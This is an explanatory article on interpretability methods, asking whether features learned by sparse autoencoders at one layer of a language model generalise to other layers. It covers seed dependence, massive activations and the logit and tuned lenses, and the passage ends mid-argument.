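# Whether the features found at one layer of a language model generalise to other layers

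## Layers, features and feature dictionaries

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, its internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so interpretability researchers try to break them up into features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a line of code having a bug. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a large dictionary of candidate features from samples of the first network's internal state.

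Researchers usually train such a dictionary on a single layer. They have not settled how far what holds at that layer also holds at the others, so the features found there may not describe the model as a whole.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, an "unembedding" step converts the vector at each position into scores for all possible next tokens. Researchers usually count layers by blocks, so "layer 10" refers to the vectors just after a particular block.

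A block does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + block(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector at one token position at layer l, known as the activation vector, and block(x(l)) is everything that attention and the MLP add on the way to the next layer. (The notation hides two details. Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, and the MLP works on the vector after attention has added its share.) Written out from the start, the equation is a plain sum:

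x(l) = embedding + update 1 + update 2 + … + update l

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and the stream does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Models rescale the vector each time a layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. This doesn't change the sum itself, but it means that the size of any one contribution matters mainly relative to the rest.

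### Features as directions, and superposition

The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If v is the direction for "this text is in French", the projection v·x measures how strongly the model represents that property at activation vector x, and adding a multiple of v to x should push the model towards French. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of this assumption, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they describe only some. The weak version has a good deal of support, but the strong version has known counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

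One might hope to skip the search for directions and read the coordinates of the vector one by one. In theory that cannot work in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no coordinate has a special claim to mean anything. (In practice the coordinates turn out to be somewhat special after all. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame a quirk of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights in training.)

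A second obstacle is that a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably needs to represent far more than d properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use directions that are only nearly at right angles, because a high-dimensional space can hold a great many of them. This causes interference, in which a strong feature produces a faint false reading on every direction that overlaps with its own. The interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at any one token.

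Elhage and colleagues roughly calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though. Part of the evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen even when features do not outnumber neurons.

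### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activation vectors really are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to recover the set from enough examples. An SAE attempts this by rewriting each activation vector as such a sum and learning from its errors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

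x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, or latent. That row is the latent's encoder direction. Multiplying E by x − b, where x is the input and b is a learned offset, gives each latent a score. The TopK rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list of latent activations, z. The decoder D has one column for each latent, its decoder direction. The output x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared distance between input and output, |x − x̂|².

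This example follows the three-dimensional input x = (3, 2, 0.1) through a feature dictionary with four latents and k = 2. For simplicity, the offset is zero and each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.72 | 0 |

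The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0), and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Latent 4's score of 1.72 is almost entirely interference, because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1. TopK discards this score. If the SAE had kept all four scores, the output would have been about (4.03, 2, −1.28) and the loss about 2.96.

In practice, the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent can differ. Gao and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but do not constrain the two to stay the same during training. This matters when comparing latents across layers, because the encoder direction determines when a latent is active and the decoder direction determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. Two latents can have similar encoder directions but different decoder directions, or the reverse.

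Other designs also keep the number of active latents low. The original design sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the activations. This penalty also makes all activations too small. A third design, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any score below it. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it in advance, commonly at between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues.

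A latent is an entry in a learned dictionary and need not correspond to any feature of the model. A latent is called dead if it has stopped activating, typically if it has stayed at zero for 10 million tokens. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder and decoder with matching weights and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A dictionary can therefore have fewer working latents than its nominal size suggests, and two dictionaries of the same nominal size may have quite different numbers of working latents.

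Live latents can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that fails to activate on the word "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Someone who compared that latent with a cleaner one at the next layer might mistake a difference between the dictionaries for a difference between the layers.

### Why one layer at a time

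In the equations above, x is the activation vector from one place in the model. The SAE reconstructs that same vector, and its loss doesn't include other layers, so covering more layers this way takes more training runs. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) estimate that training one SAE on all the layers takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer on the same number of tokens.

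There is also a more principled argument for using only one layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, suspect that models often "smear" a feature across several layers, each of which computes part of it. A dictionary trained on the output of one MLP would capture only a fragment of such a feature. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary trained there might capture the whole feature. They acknowledge that this dictionary would still miss any part of the feature that later layers compute.

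Which layer to choose is largely a matter of judgement. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues preferred a layer near the end, late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of how far transformers generalise, uses the company Goodfire's dictionary for layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. That dictionary has 65,536 latents for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. All of these choices assume that layers differ in what they hold, so they give no reason to think that the other layers look like the chosen one.

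Public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope offer dictionaries for many layers of one model, but each dictionary is trained separately, so latent 512 at layer 10 has no stated relation to latent 512, or any other latent, at layer 11. The numbering comes from the random starting point of training, and shuffling a dictionary's latents would not change its loss. Even if the model represented identical features at both layers, the two dictionaries would list them in unrelated orders, and someone would have to work out which entries match. Lawson and colleagues note that doing this automatically is not straightforward. The obvious method is to look for latents with similar decoder directions, but this relies on a direction meaning the same thing at both layers. Its meaning may change from one layer to the next, which researchers call representation drift.

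### Persistence and rewriting

The update equation supports two opposite expectations. Take a feature with direction v and project both sides onto it:

v·x(l+1) = v·x(l) + v·block(x(l))

If the block adds nothing along v, the last term is zero and the feature's reading is the same at the next layer. Elhage and colleagues write that information, once added, "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it". With thousands of dimensions available, most updates might well leave most features unchanged.

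Measurements give this some support. Lawson and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of activation vectors at adjacent layers, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. But this test is coarse, because a few large components can dominate the similarity of two whole vectors, and many small features could change without affecting it much.

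Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tested how well earlier activation vectors predict later ones. They fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between selected layers of two open models, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The map explained a large fraction of the variation at the later layer, though in Gemma the fraction fell as the layers got further apart. They then trained the later SAEs only on what the map had failed to predict. In Pythia, with dictionaries at four layers, the new SAEs' decoder directions overlapped less than those of ordinary SAEs. The new SAEs also recovered less of the raw variation in the activation vectors, 78% to 86% compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions, each computed from the unmodified model's activations, the new SAEs preserved the model's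 predictions better at every sparsity level. The researchers attribute this to ordinary dictionaries at different layers using capacity to relearn the same information carried forward through the model.

That is good evidence that information persists, but weaker evidence that directions do, because the fitted matrix can rotate the space. The matrix could predict a feature perfectly even if the feature pointed in very different directions at layers 6 and 12.

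The same equation also supports the case for rewriting, since v·block(x(l)) need not be zero and a block's purpose is to compute something new. The embedding of the word "bank" depends on that word alone, so no feature for "river bank, as opposed to a financial one" can be active before attention has brought in the context. Blocks may also remove existing information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading a component and writing its negative, though they note that this may happen only under certain conditions. A contribution that no block changes can still become smaller relative to the whole activation vector, whose average length Lawson and colleagues found grows from layer to layer. If the length doubles while a feature's own component stays the same, layer normalisation halves that component in the next block's input.

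We can't tell from the equation alone which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ from feature to feature. Whether features carry over between layers matters more in deeper models, since researchers often study only one layer or a handful. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and GPT-3 has 96. The best-known dictionaries for production models, those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, each cover a single layer. If an auditor searches such a dictionary for signs of deception and finds none, that is some evidence about the whole model only if features carry over, and even then the dictionary may have missed features at its own layer. Otherwise, the auditor has evidence about one layer and still has dozens to check.

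## Four things that "the feature generalises" can mean

Suppose a researcher finds a latent for French text at layer 10 and reports that the feature generalises to layer 20. This might mean that the same direction represents French at both layers, or only that some latent at layer 20 also activates on French text. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the other.

### The four claims

Write vᵢ(l) for the direction, scaled to length 1, that stands for feature i at layer l. For two layers l and m, researchers can have any of these claims in mind:

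1. Same direction: vᵢ(l) and vᵢ(m) are the same, or nearly so.
2. One map: a single matrix M carries every feature's direction across, so that M vᵢ(l) points along vᵢ(m) for all i.
3. Same inputs: some latent at layer l and some latent at layer m activate on the same tokens, whatever their directions.
4. Same effect: adding or removing the feature at layer l changes the model's output in the same way as adding or removing it at layer m.

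The one-map claim is about all the features together, whereas each of the others can be true of one feature and false of another.

If every feature keeps its direction, the one-map claim is true, because M can leave every vector unchanged. But the one-map claim can also be true when the directions change, because M could be a rotation that turns every feature at right angles to its old direction. A researcher who compared directions would then conclude that nothing had carried over.

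A direction can also stay the same across layers while the inputs that activate it change. At layer 5, a model's French direction might be present only on French words. By layer 20, attention might have added the same direction to English names in a French document. A latent along that direction would then activate on many more tokens at layer 20 than at layer 5.

Suppose an attention head at layer 12 copies a feature for plural subjects, as in "the dogs", to the position where the model predicts the verb. Removing the feature from the subject's position at layer 8 could change "are" to "is". Removing it there at layer 20 would not affect the verb, because the head has already copied it. The feature is present on the same inputs at both layers, but removing it has different effects.

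Two latents can also have similar effects on the output but activate on different text. Adding either a layer 8 latent for "this text is French" or a layer 30 latent for "the next word is French" could push the output towards French. Only the later one would activate at the end of an English sentence that asks for a French translation.

### Representation drift

Representation drift makes the same-direction claim fail, but how much that matters depends on whether features drift together. If one matrix describes the drift, researchers can estimate that matrix and undo the drift. The tuned lens, which fits one affine map per layer, relies on something close to this. If each feature drifts in its own way, researchers need a method that tracks each feature separately, such as a crosscoder, which gives each latent its own direction at every layer.

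A feature's direction may change only slightly between neighbouring layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that the activations of individual residual stream coordinates show strong continuity across layers. But small changes can add up. A direction that turned 5 degrees at every layer, always in the same plane, would have a cosine similarity of 0.996 between neighbouring layers but be at right angles to its starting point after 18 layers.

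A block's input can change across layers even if the stream does not. Layer normalisation rescales the activation vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that differs between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examines the gains in front of the MLPs in 16 language models and finds that they grow and rotate with depth, with about 99% of dimensions following a shared trajectory. So a feature whose direction in the stream stays the same reaches the MLPs at layers 5 and 25 with its coordinates weighted differently. This is a reason to doubt that the same direction has the same effect at distant layers, but it does not measure that effect.

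### Three features and one matrix

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the one-map claim and the same-inputs claim. Three features, A, B and C, point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees at one layer, and at 60, 90 and 240 degrees at the next.

| Feature | Direction at the first layer | Direction at the next layer | Where the matrix sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 60° | 60° |
| B | 120° | 90° | 90° |
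| C | 240° | 240° | 255° |

In two dimensions, knowing where a matrix sends A and B is enough to know where it sends everything else. The three original directions add up to zero, so C = −A − B, and therefore

MC = −MA − MB = −(0.5, 0.87) − (0, 1) = (−0.5, −1.87)

This vector points at 255 degrees, but C's actual direction is 240 degrees. Allowing the matrix to stretch or shrink A and B does not help, because the predicted direction of C then lies strictly between 240 and 270 degrees. Adding an offset, as in an affine map, does not help either, because a feature's direction is the difference between the activation vectors with and without the feature, and the offset cancels out of that difference.

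So the one-map claim fails, even though C's direction is exactly the same at both layers. The same-inputs claim can still hold. Suppose each input contains only one of the features, and we train an SAE with k = 1 at each layer. If each SAE's latents lie along the features' directions, the latent for A has the highest score whenever A is present, at both layers, and the same is true for B and C. Only a nonlinear block could change the directions in this way, and real blocks are nonlinear.

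The matrix is off by only 15 degrees here, a cosine similarity of 0.97, which most researchers would accept as a match. If C had moved to 150 degrees, the matrix would have been off by 105 degrees.

The example needs superposition, here three features in two dimensions. With only A and B, some matrix would always fit, wherever they went. In general, if a model has no more features than dimensions and their directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some matrix can map them to any new directions. The one-map claim would then be true whatever the model did, so confirming it would be uninformative. Gemma-2-2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If it represents 16,384 features, the new directions of 2,304 independent ones determine the matrix, and the claim then predicts the directions of the remaining 14,080, which could easily be wrong. A fair test should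 therefore fit the matrix on some features and check it on others.

### Similarity by chance

A cosine of 0.3 between two latents at different layers would almost never arise by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The cosine of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. Tests across layers usually pick the closest of many candidates, which raises the chance level. The best of N random candidates in d dimensions reaches a cosine of roughly √(2 ln N / d), or about 0.09 for 16,384 candidates (the formula slightly overstates the value).

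Real dictionaries have a higher chance level than this because their directions are not random. They are trained on activation vectors, which vary much more along some directions than others. If two otherwise unrelated decoder directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same dominant direction, that shared component alone contributes 0.25 to the cosine between them. A dictionary's directions can also concentrate in part of the space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number of dimensions that groups of GPT-2 latents occupy. It was about 80% of the full 768 for latents that recur across training runs and 59% to 65% for those that rarely do.

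A better baseline keeps the uneven distribution of activations and removes only what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents recurred reliably from one SAE to another, yet many of the latents' explanations scored highly under an automated method. Plausible explanations for a pair of latents are therefore weak evidence of a real match. Another baseline, which takes less compute, keeps the trained dictionaries and shuffles the pairing of their latents.

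### Growing vectors and massive activations

Activation vectors get longer with depth, so any test that depends on size also needs a correction for scale. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that their length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this growth tends to happen whenever the updates point partly along the existing stream, and makes it harder for later layers to change the stream much. A block also has difficulty cancelling old content, because layer normalisation removes the vector's length from the block's input.

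The length of activation vectors affects distances, activation thresholds and steering strengths, but not cosines. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at a layer where activation vectors have length 50 is a push of 20%. At a later layer where they are 4.3 times longer, the same vector is a push of less than 5%. A weaker response there could be due entirely to the longer activation vectors, so a fair test of the same-effect claim should scale the push to their typical length at each layer.

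A few very large values cause a different problem. In many models, early MLPs write these values, called massive activations, into a few coordinates at a few tokens. Other positions then attend to those tokens largely regardless of the tokens' content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations caused 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activation vectors to lie along a single direction, the first principal component, in the middle layers of ten models.

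This makes "variance explained" a poor guide to how much content a method has captured. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and a method reproduces it almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance that the method misses is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

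The same problem can affect maps between layers. In Pythia-1.4B the dominant direction holds 93% to 94% of the variance at both layer 3 and layer 12, so a map that predicted only this direction could still look excellent. Poduval and colleagues fitted affine maps in that model, and some of the variance their maps explained may have come from this direction. Leaving out the first token sometimes fixes the problem. It lowers the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%.

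### Two dictionaries for the same layer

In practice we have an SAE's latents, not feature directions we can simply look up, as the discussion so far has assumed. Training the SAE again from a different random start (a different seed) gives different latents, and how much they differ matters a great deal for comparing layers.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained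 on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others, though many of these were easy to interpret.

Earlier results had shown more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs at layers 2, 6 and 10 were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier high figures came from smaller dictionaries with the older design, which penalises the sum of activations. They also found more agreement with that design. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced agreement, while longer training increased it.

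Agreement also varies with depth. Paulo and Belrose found it roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. Gerasimov and colleagues studied this in more detail with residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

| Model | Layer | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% of runs |
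|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42% | 14% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

The size of the dictionary can matter more than the layer. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, quadrupling the dictionary size raised the share of latents that almost never recur from 6% to 47%. Longer training reduces this share only up to a point. In GPT-2, it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

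Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that fail to recur matter less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, and that they tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". But these latents are not simply noise, because as a group they span much the same part of the space in every run. One explanation is that the model has packed many features into a few dimensions, where several sets of directions work equally well for an SAE. The researchers built an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and another 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but the latents for those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that packing can make latents unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

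Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were unreliable in most of their models. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model and ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. Across whole dictionaries, between 47% and 66% of latents had a match in an SAE trained with another seed, but only about three of the top 50 in GPT-2 did.

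Massive activations are again the cause. An SAE can reproduce the dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with two latents that lean away from it in opposite directions, so that their sideways components cancel. The pair can lean in any sideways direction, so there are infinitely many solutions, and SAEs trained from different seeds learn different ones. Removing one latent of the pair leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed latent look important. Delisle and Tan largely prevented this in GPT-2 by adding a small penalty on the size of activations, which raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%.

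In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the size of the problem depended on the layer. Sharing among the top 50 was 14% at layer 3 and 8% at layer 12, but 96% at the final layer, where the dominant direction holds only 11% of the variance. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the figures for layers 3 and 12 to 68% and 92%. In the main experiments, removing it had much less effect on dictionaries as a whole, where sharing stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is so unstable, but not most of the seed dependence.

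### When matching latents do different things

All of these studies count two features as a match when their directions agree, which supports only the same-direction claim. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether latents that match in this way also have the same effect. The experiment used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. Li removed one latent from the encoder's activations and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with its closest counterpart from a sparse autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size.

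In DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed at layer 6 and about 41% passed at layer 11 with dictionaries of the same size, though Li had used the layer 11 setting to develop the test. Halving the dictionary size at layer 11 raised the pass rate to 70%. In SigLIP, 41% passed at layer 11. The SAEs at layer 6 had 552 active latents per token, compared with 76 for the half-width SAEs, so depth may not be the main reason for the low pass rate at layer 6. Shuffling the pairs reduced the pass rate to zero.

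Li also gives a formula for how much two latents differ in what they add at their own layer, relative to what the first one adds:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The same-direction claim concerns c, and the same-inputs claim mostly concerns ρ. If two latents activate identically, ρ and r are both 1. But if their decoder cosine is 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, their error is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. A cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee a low error either. Li made copies of SAEs in which every latent kept its decoder direction but was given another latent's encoder. All 640 pairs had a cosine of 1, and all 640 failed.

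An error below 0.25 at the layer predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer but failed at the output, with an error of 0.45, on images that Li had not used before.

### What a mismatch between layers is worth

Suppose someone trains one dictionary on layer 6 of GPT-2 and another on layer 7, and finds that 45% of the layer 6 latents have a match at layer 7. This would not show that the model rewrites most of its features between the two layers, because Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for layer 6 alone match on only 47% of latents. The other 53% would lack a match even if the model had changed nothing, and the extra layer would add only about 2 percentage points to that.

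The seed control therefore requires training at least two dictionaries on each layer, with different seeds, and comparing agreement between layers with agreement within each layer. Each layer needs its own control because seed agreement varies so much with depth. In GPT-2, matches between layers 10 and 11 might be more common than matches between layers 4 and 5 simply because later dictionaries are more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which recur across seeds are much more likely to have a close match at the next layer, which suggests that many apparent changes between layers come from latents that do not recur across seeds.

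Using the same seed at every layer does not solve the problem and can hide it. Two dictionaries that start with identical directions may end up with similar ones partly because neither has moved far. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from one seed. They therefore suspect that the good results of SAE Match, a method for pairing latents across layers, depend partly on that shared start.

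## The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers can also compare layers by applying the model's own unembedding step to an earlier layer. This doesn't require training a dictionary, so it avoids the problem of differences between seeds. If the resulting predictions are sensible at layer 10, that layer must represent some of its content in the same way as the last layer. If they are nonsense, either the content is not there yet or it lies along different directions.

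### Applying the last step early

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 under the name "logit lens". (Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities.) After the last layer, L, a model computes

scores = U · norm(x(L))

Here norm is the final layer normalisation, and U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Layers only add to the residual stream, so x(L) is the activation vector at an earlier layer l plus all the later updates:

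scores = U · norm(x(l) + update l+1 + … + update L)

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

logit lens(x(l)) = U · norm(x(l))

In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the model's final answer fairly steadily from one layer to the next.

A token's score is the projection of the normalised vector onto that token's row of U. The lens therefore assumes that the direction for "the next word is Paris" is the same at layer l as at the last layer. This is the same-direction claim, limited to features that the unembedding uses. The lens also assumes that the later updates average to zero, so that leaving them out doesn't favour any token.

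Either assumption can fail without the other. Suppose a model has two dimensions, two tokens and no normalisation, and its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". If the activation vector at layer l is (1, 2), the lens predicts "dog". If the later layers add (3, 0) on every input, the final vector is (4, 2) and the model predicts "cat". The direction for each token is the same at layer l and at the final layer, and adding (3, 0) to the vector before applying the lens would correct the prediction.

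Suppose instead that layer l represents "cat" along (0, 1) and "dog" along (1, 0), and that the later layers swap the two coordinates. The final vector is (2, 1), so the model again predicts "cat". This time no fixed offset works for every input, because an activation vector of (2, 1) at layer l would need the opposite correction, so the lens needs a matrix that swaps the coordinates.

### Where the logit lens fails

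The logit lens works much less well in several other models. nostalgebraist found that it extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family, and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens, which helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

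*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the current input token, rather than a plausible next token, in more than half the layers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) describes one way this can happen, in Mamba, a recurrent network that also has a residual stream. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In the earliest layers, the activation vector is still close to the input token's embedding, so that token gets a high score.

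A lens can also give plausible predictions that are systematically off. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if its average probability for each token over a whole dataset matches the model's. They measured bias with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically gave the tokens the model uses probabilities 16 to 32 times too low. For comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M relative to Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, was only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias makes it hard to treat its predictions as a record of evidence building up over the layers, because anyone who knew the bias could predict which way the predictions would move.

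### One translator for each layer

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both a constant offset and a change of directions:

tuned lens(x(l)) = U · norm(A(l) x(l) + b(l))

The offset b(l) represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A(l) allows the directions to differ from those at the last layer. Together they form the translator for layer l. Every translator starts as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Training adjusts the translator to minimise the KL divergence of the lens's predictions from the model's final ones, while the model, including U, stays fixed.

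The training target is the model's own output rather than the token that actually comes next, so training does not push a translator to learn things about text that the model has not learned. Training takes only 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

The researchers tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and compared its perplexity with the logit lens's. (Perplexity measures how uncertain predictions are. A value of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens.) The tuned lens had much lower perplexity in every comparison, and its predictions improved with depth. It also had much less bias. Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent network, and found that the tuned lens again had lower perplexity at every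 layer.

### Using a translator at the wrong layer

If neighbouring layers use nearly the same directions, a translator trained on one of them should also work on the next. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each translator for Pythia 12B to every other layer. They defined the transfer penalty as the translator's prediction loss at the new layer minus its loss at the layer they trained it on. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers.

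This is some of the most direct evidence that neighbouring layers share a format, but the penalty is a flawed measure. Later layers contain more information about the final prediction, so moving a translator to a later layer can lower its loss even if it fits badly there. Suppose the translator for layer 10 has a loss of 5.0 at layer 10 and 4.9 at layer 12, while layer 12's own translator has a loss of 4.5. The penalty is −0.1, which looks like perfect transfer, but the loss is 0.4 higher than with layer 12's own translator. Comparing the borrowed translator with the new layer's own would avoid this problem.

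The researchers also measured how much the activation vectors change with depth. They computed the covariance matrix at each layer, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. To compare two layers, they treated the matrices as long lists of numbers and took their cosine similarity. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result, much as massive activations do in other models. With these removed, similarity fell smoothly as layers got further apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which may be one reason the logit lens is inaccurate at earlier layers.

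Transfer penalties were higher between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). They were also higher when translators trained on layers with the outlier dimensions were tested on layers without them than in the reverse case. Part of this asymmetry may come from the flaw in the penalty, because the layers without the outliers are the earliest and contain the least information about the output.

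But covariance can drift between layers without any change in feature directions. Suppose two features keep the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both layers. At the first layer, their activations have variances of 4 and 1. At the second, the variances are 1 and 4, perhaps because a later block has amplified one feature and suppressed the other. The covariance similarity is 8/17, or 0.47, although neither direction has changed. Conversely, if both features have the same variance and are uncorrelated, they could rotate together by any angle and the similarity would stay at 1. We can conclude from the measured drift that the layers differ, but not whether features have changed direction or only strength.

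Belrose and colleagues also ran an experiment without a translator. They removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, so that the next block received its input from one layer earlier than usual. Removing the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions, but removing any other layer had an almost imperceptible effect. Later blocks can evidently use a vector from one layer too early, which supports the idea that neighbouring layers share a format. But skipping one layer is weak evidence about layers 10 or 20 apart, and removing a block would also have little effect if that block contributed little.

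### From predictions to features

Belrose and colleagues describe a translator as mapping from the "basis" of one layer to that of the last. It is tempting to build an argument about features on this:

1. A separate affine map for each layer recovers much of the model's final prediction.
2. So the layers hold the same content in different coordinates.
3. So we can use the maps to carry features from one layer to another.

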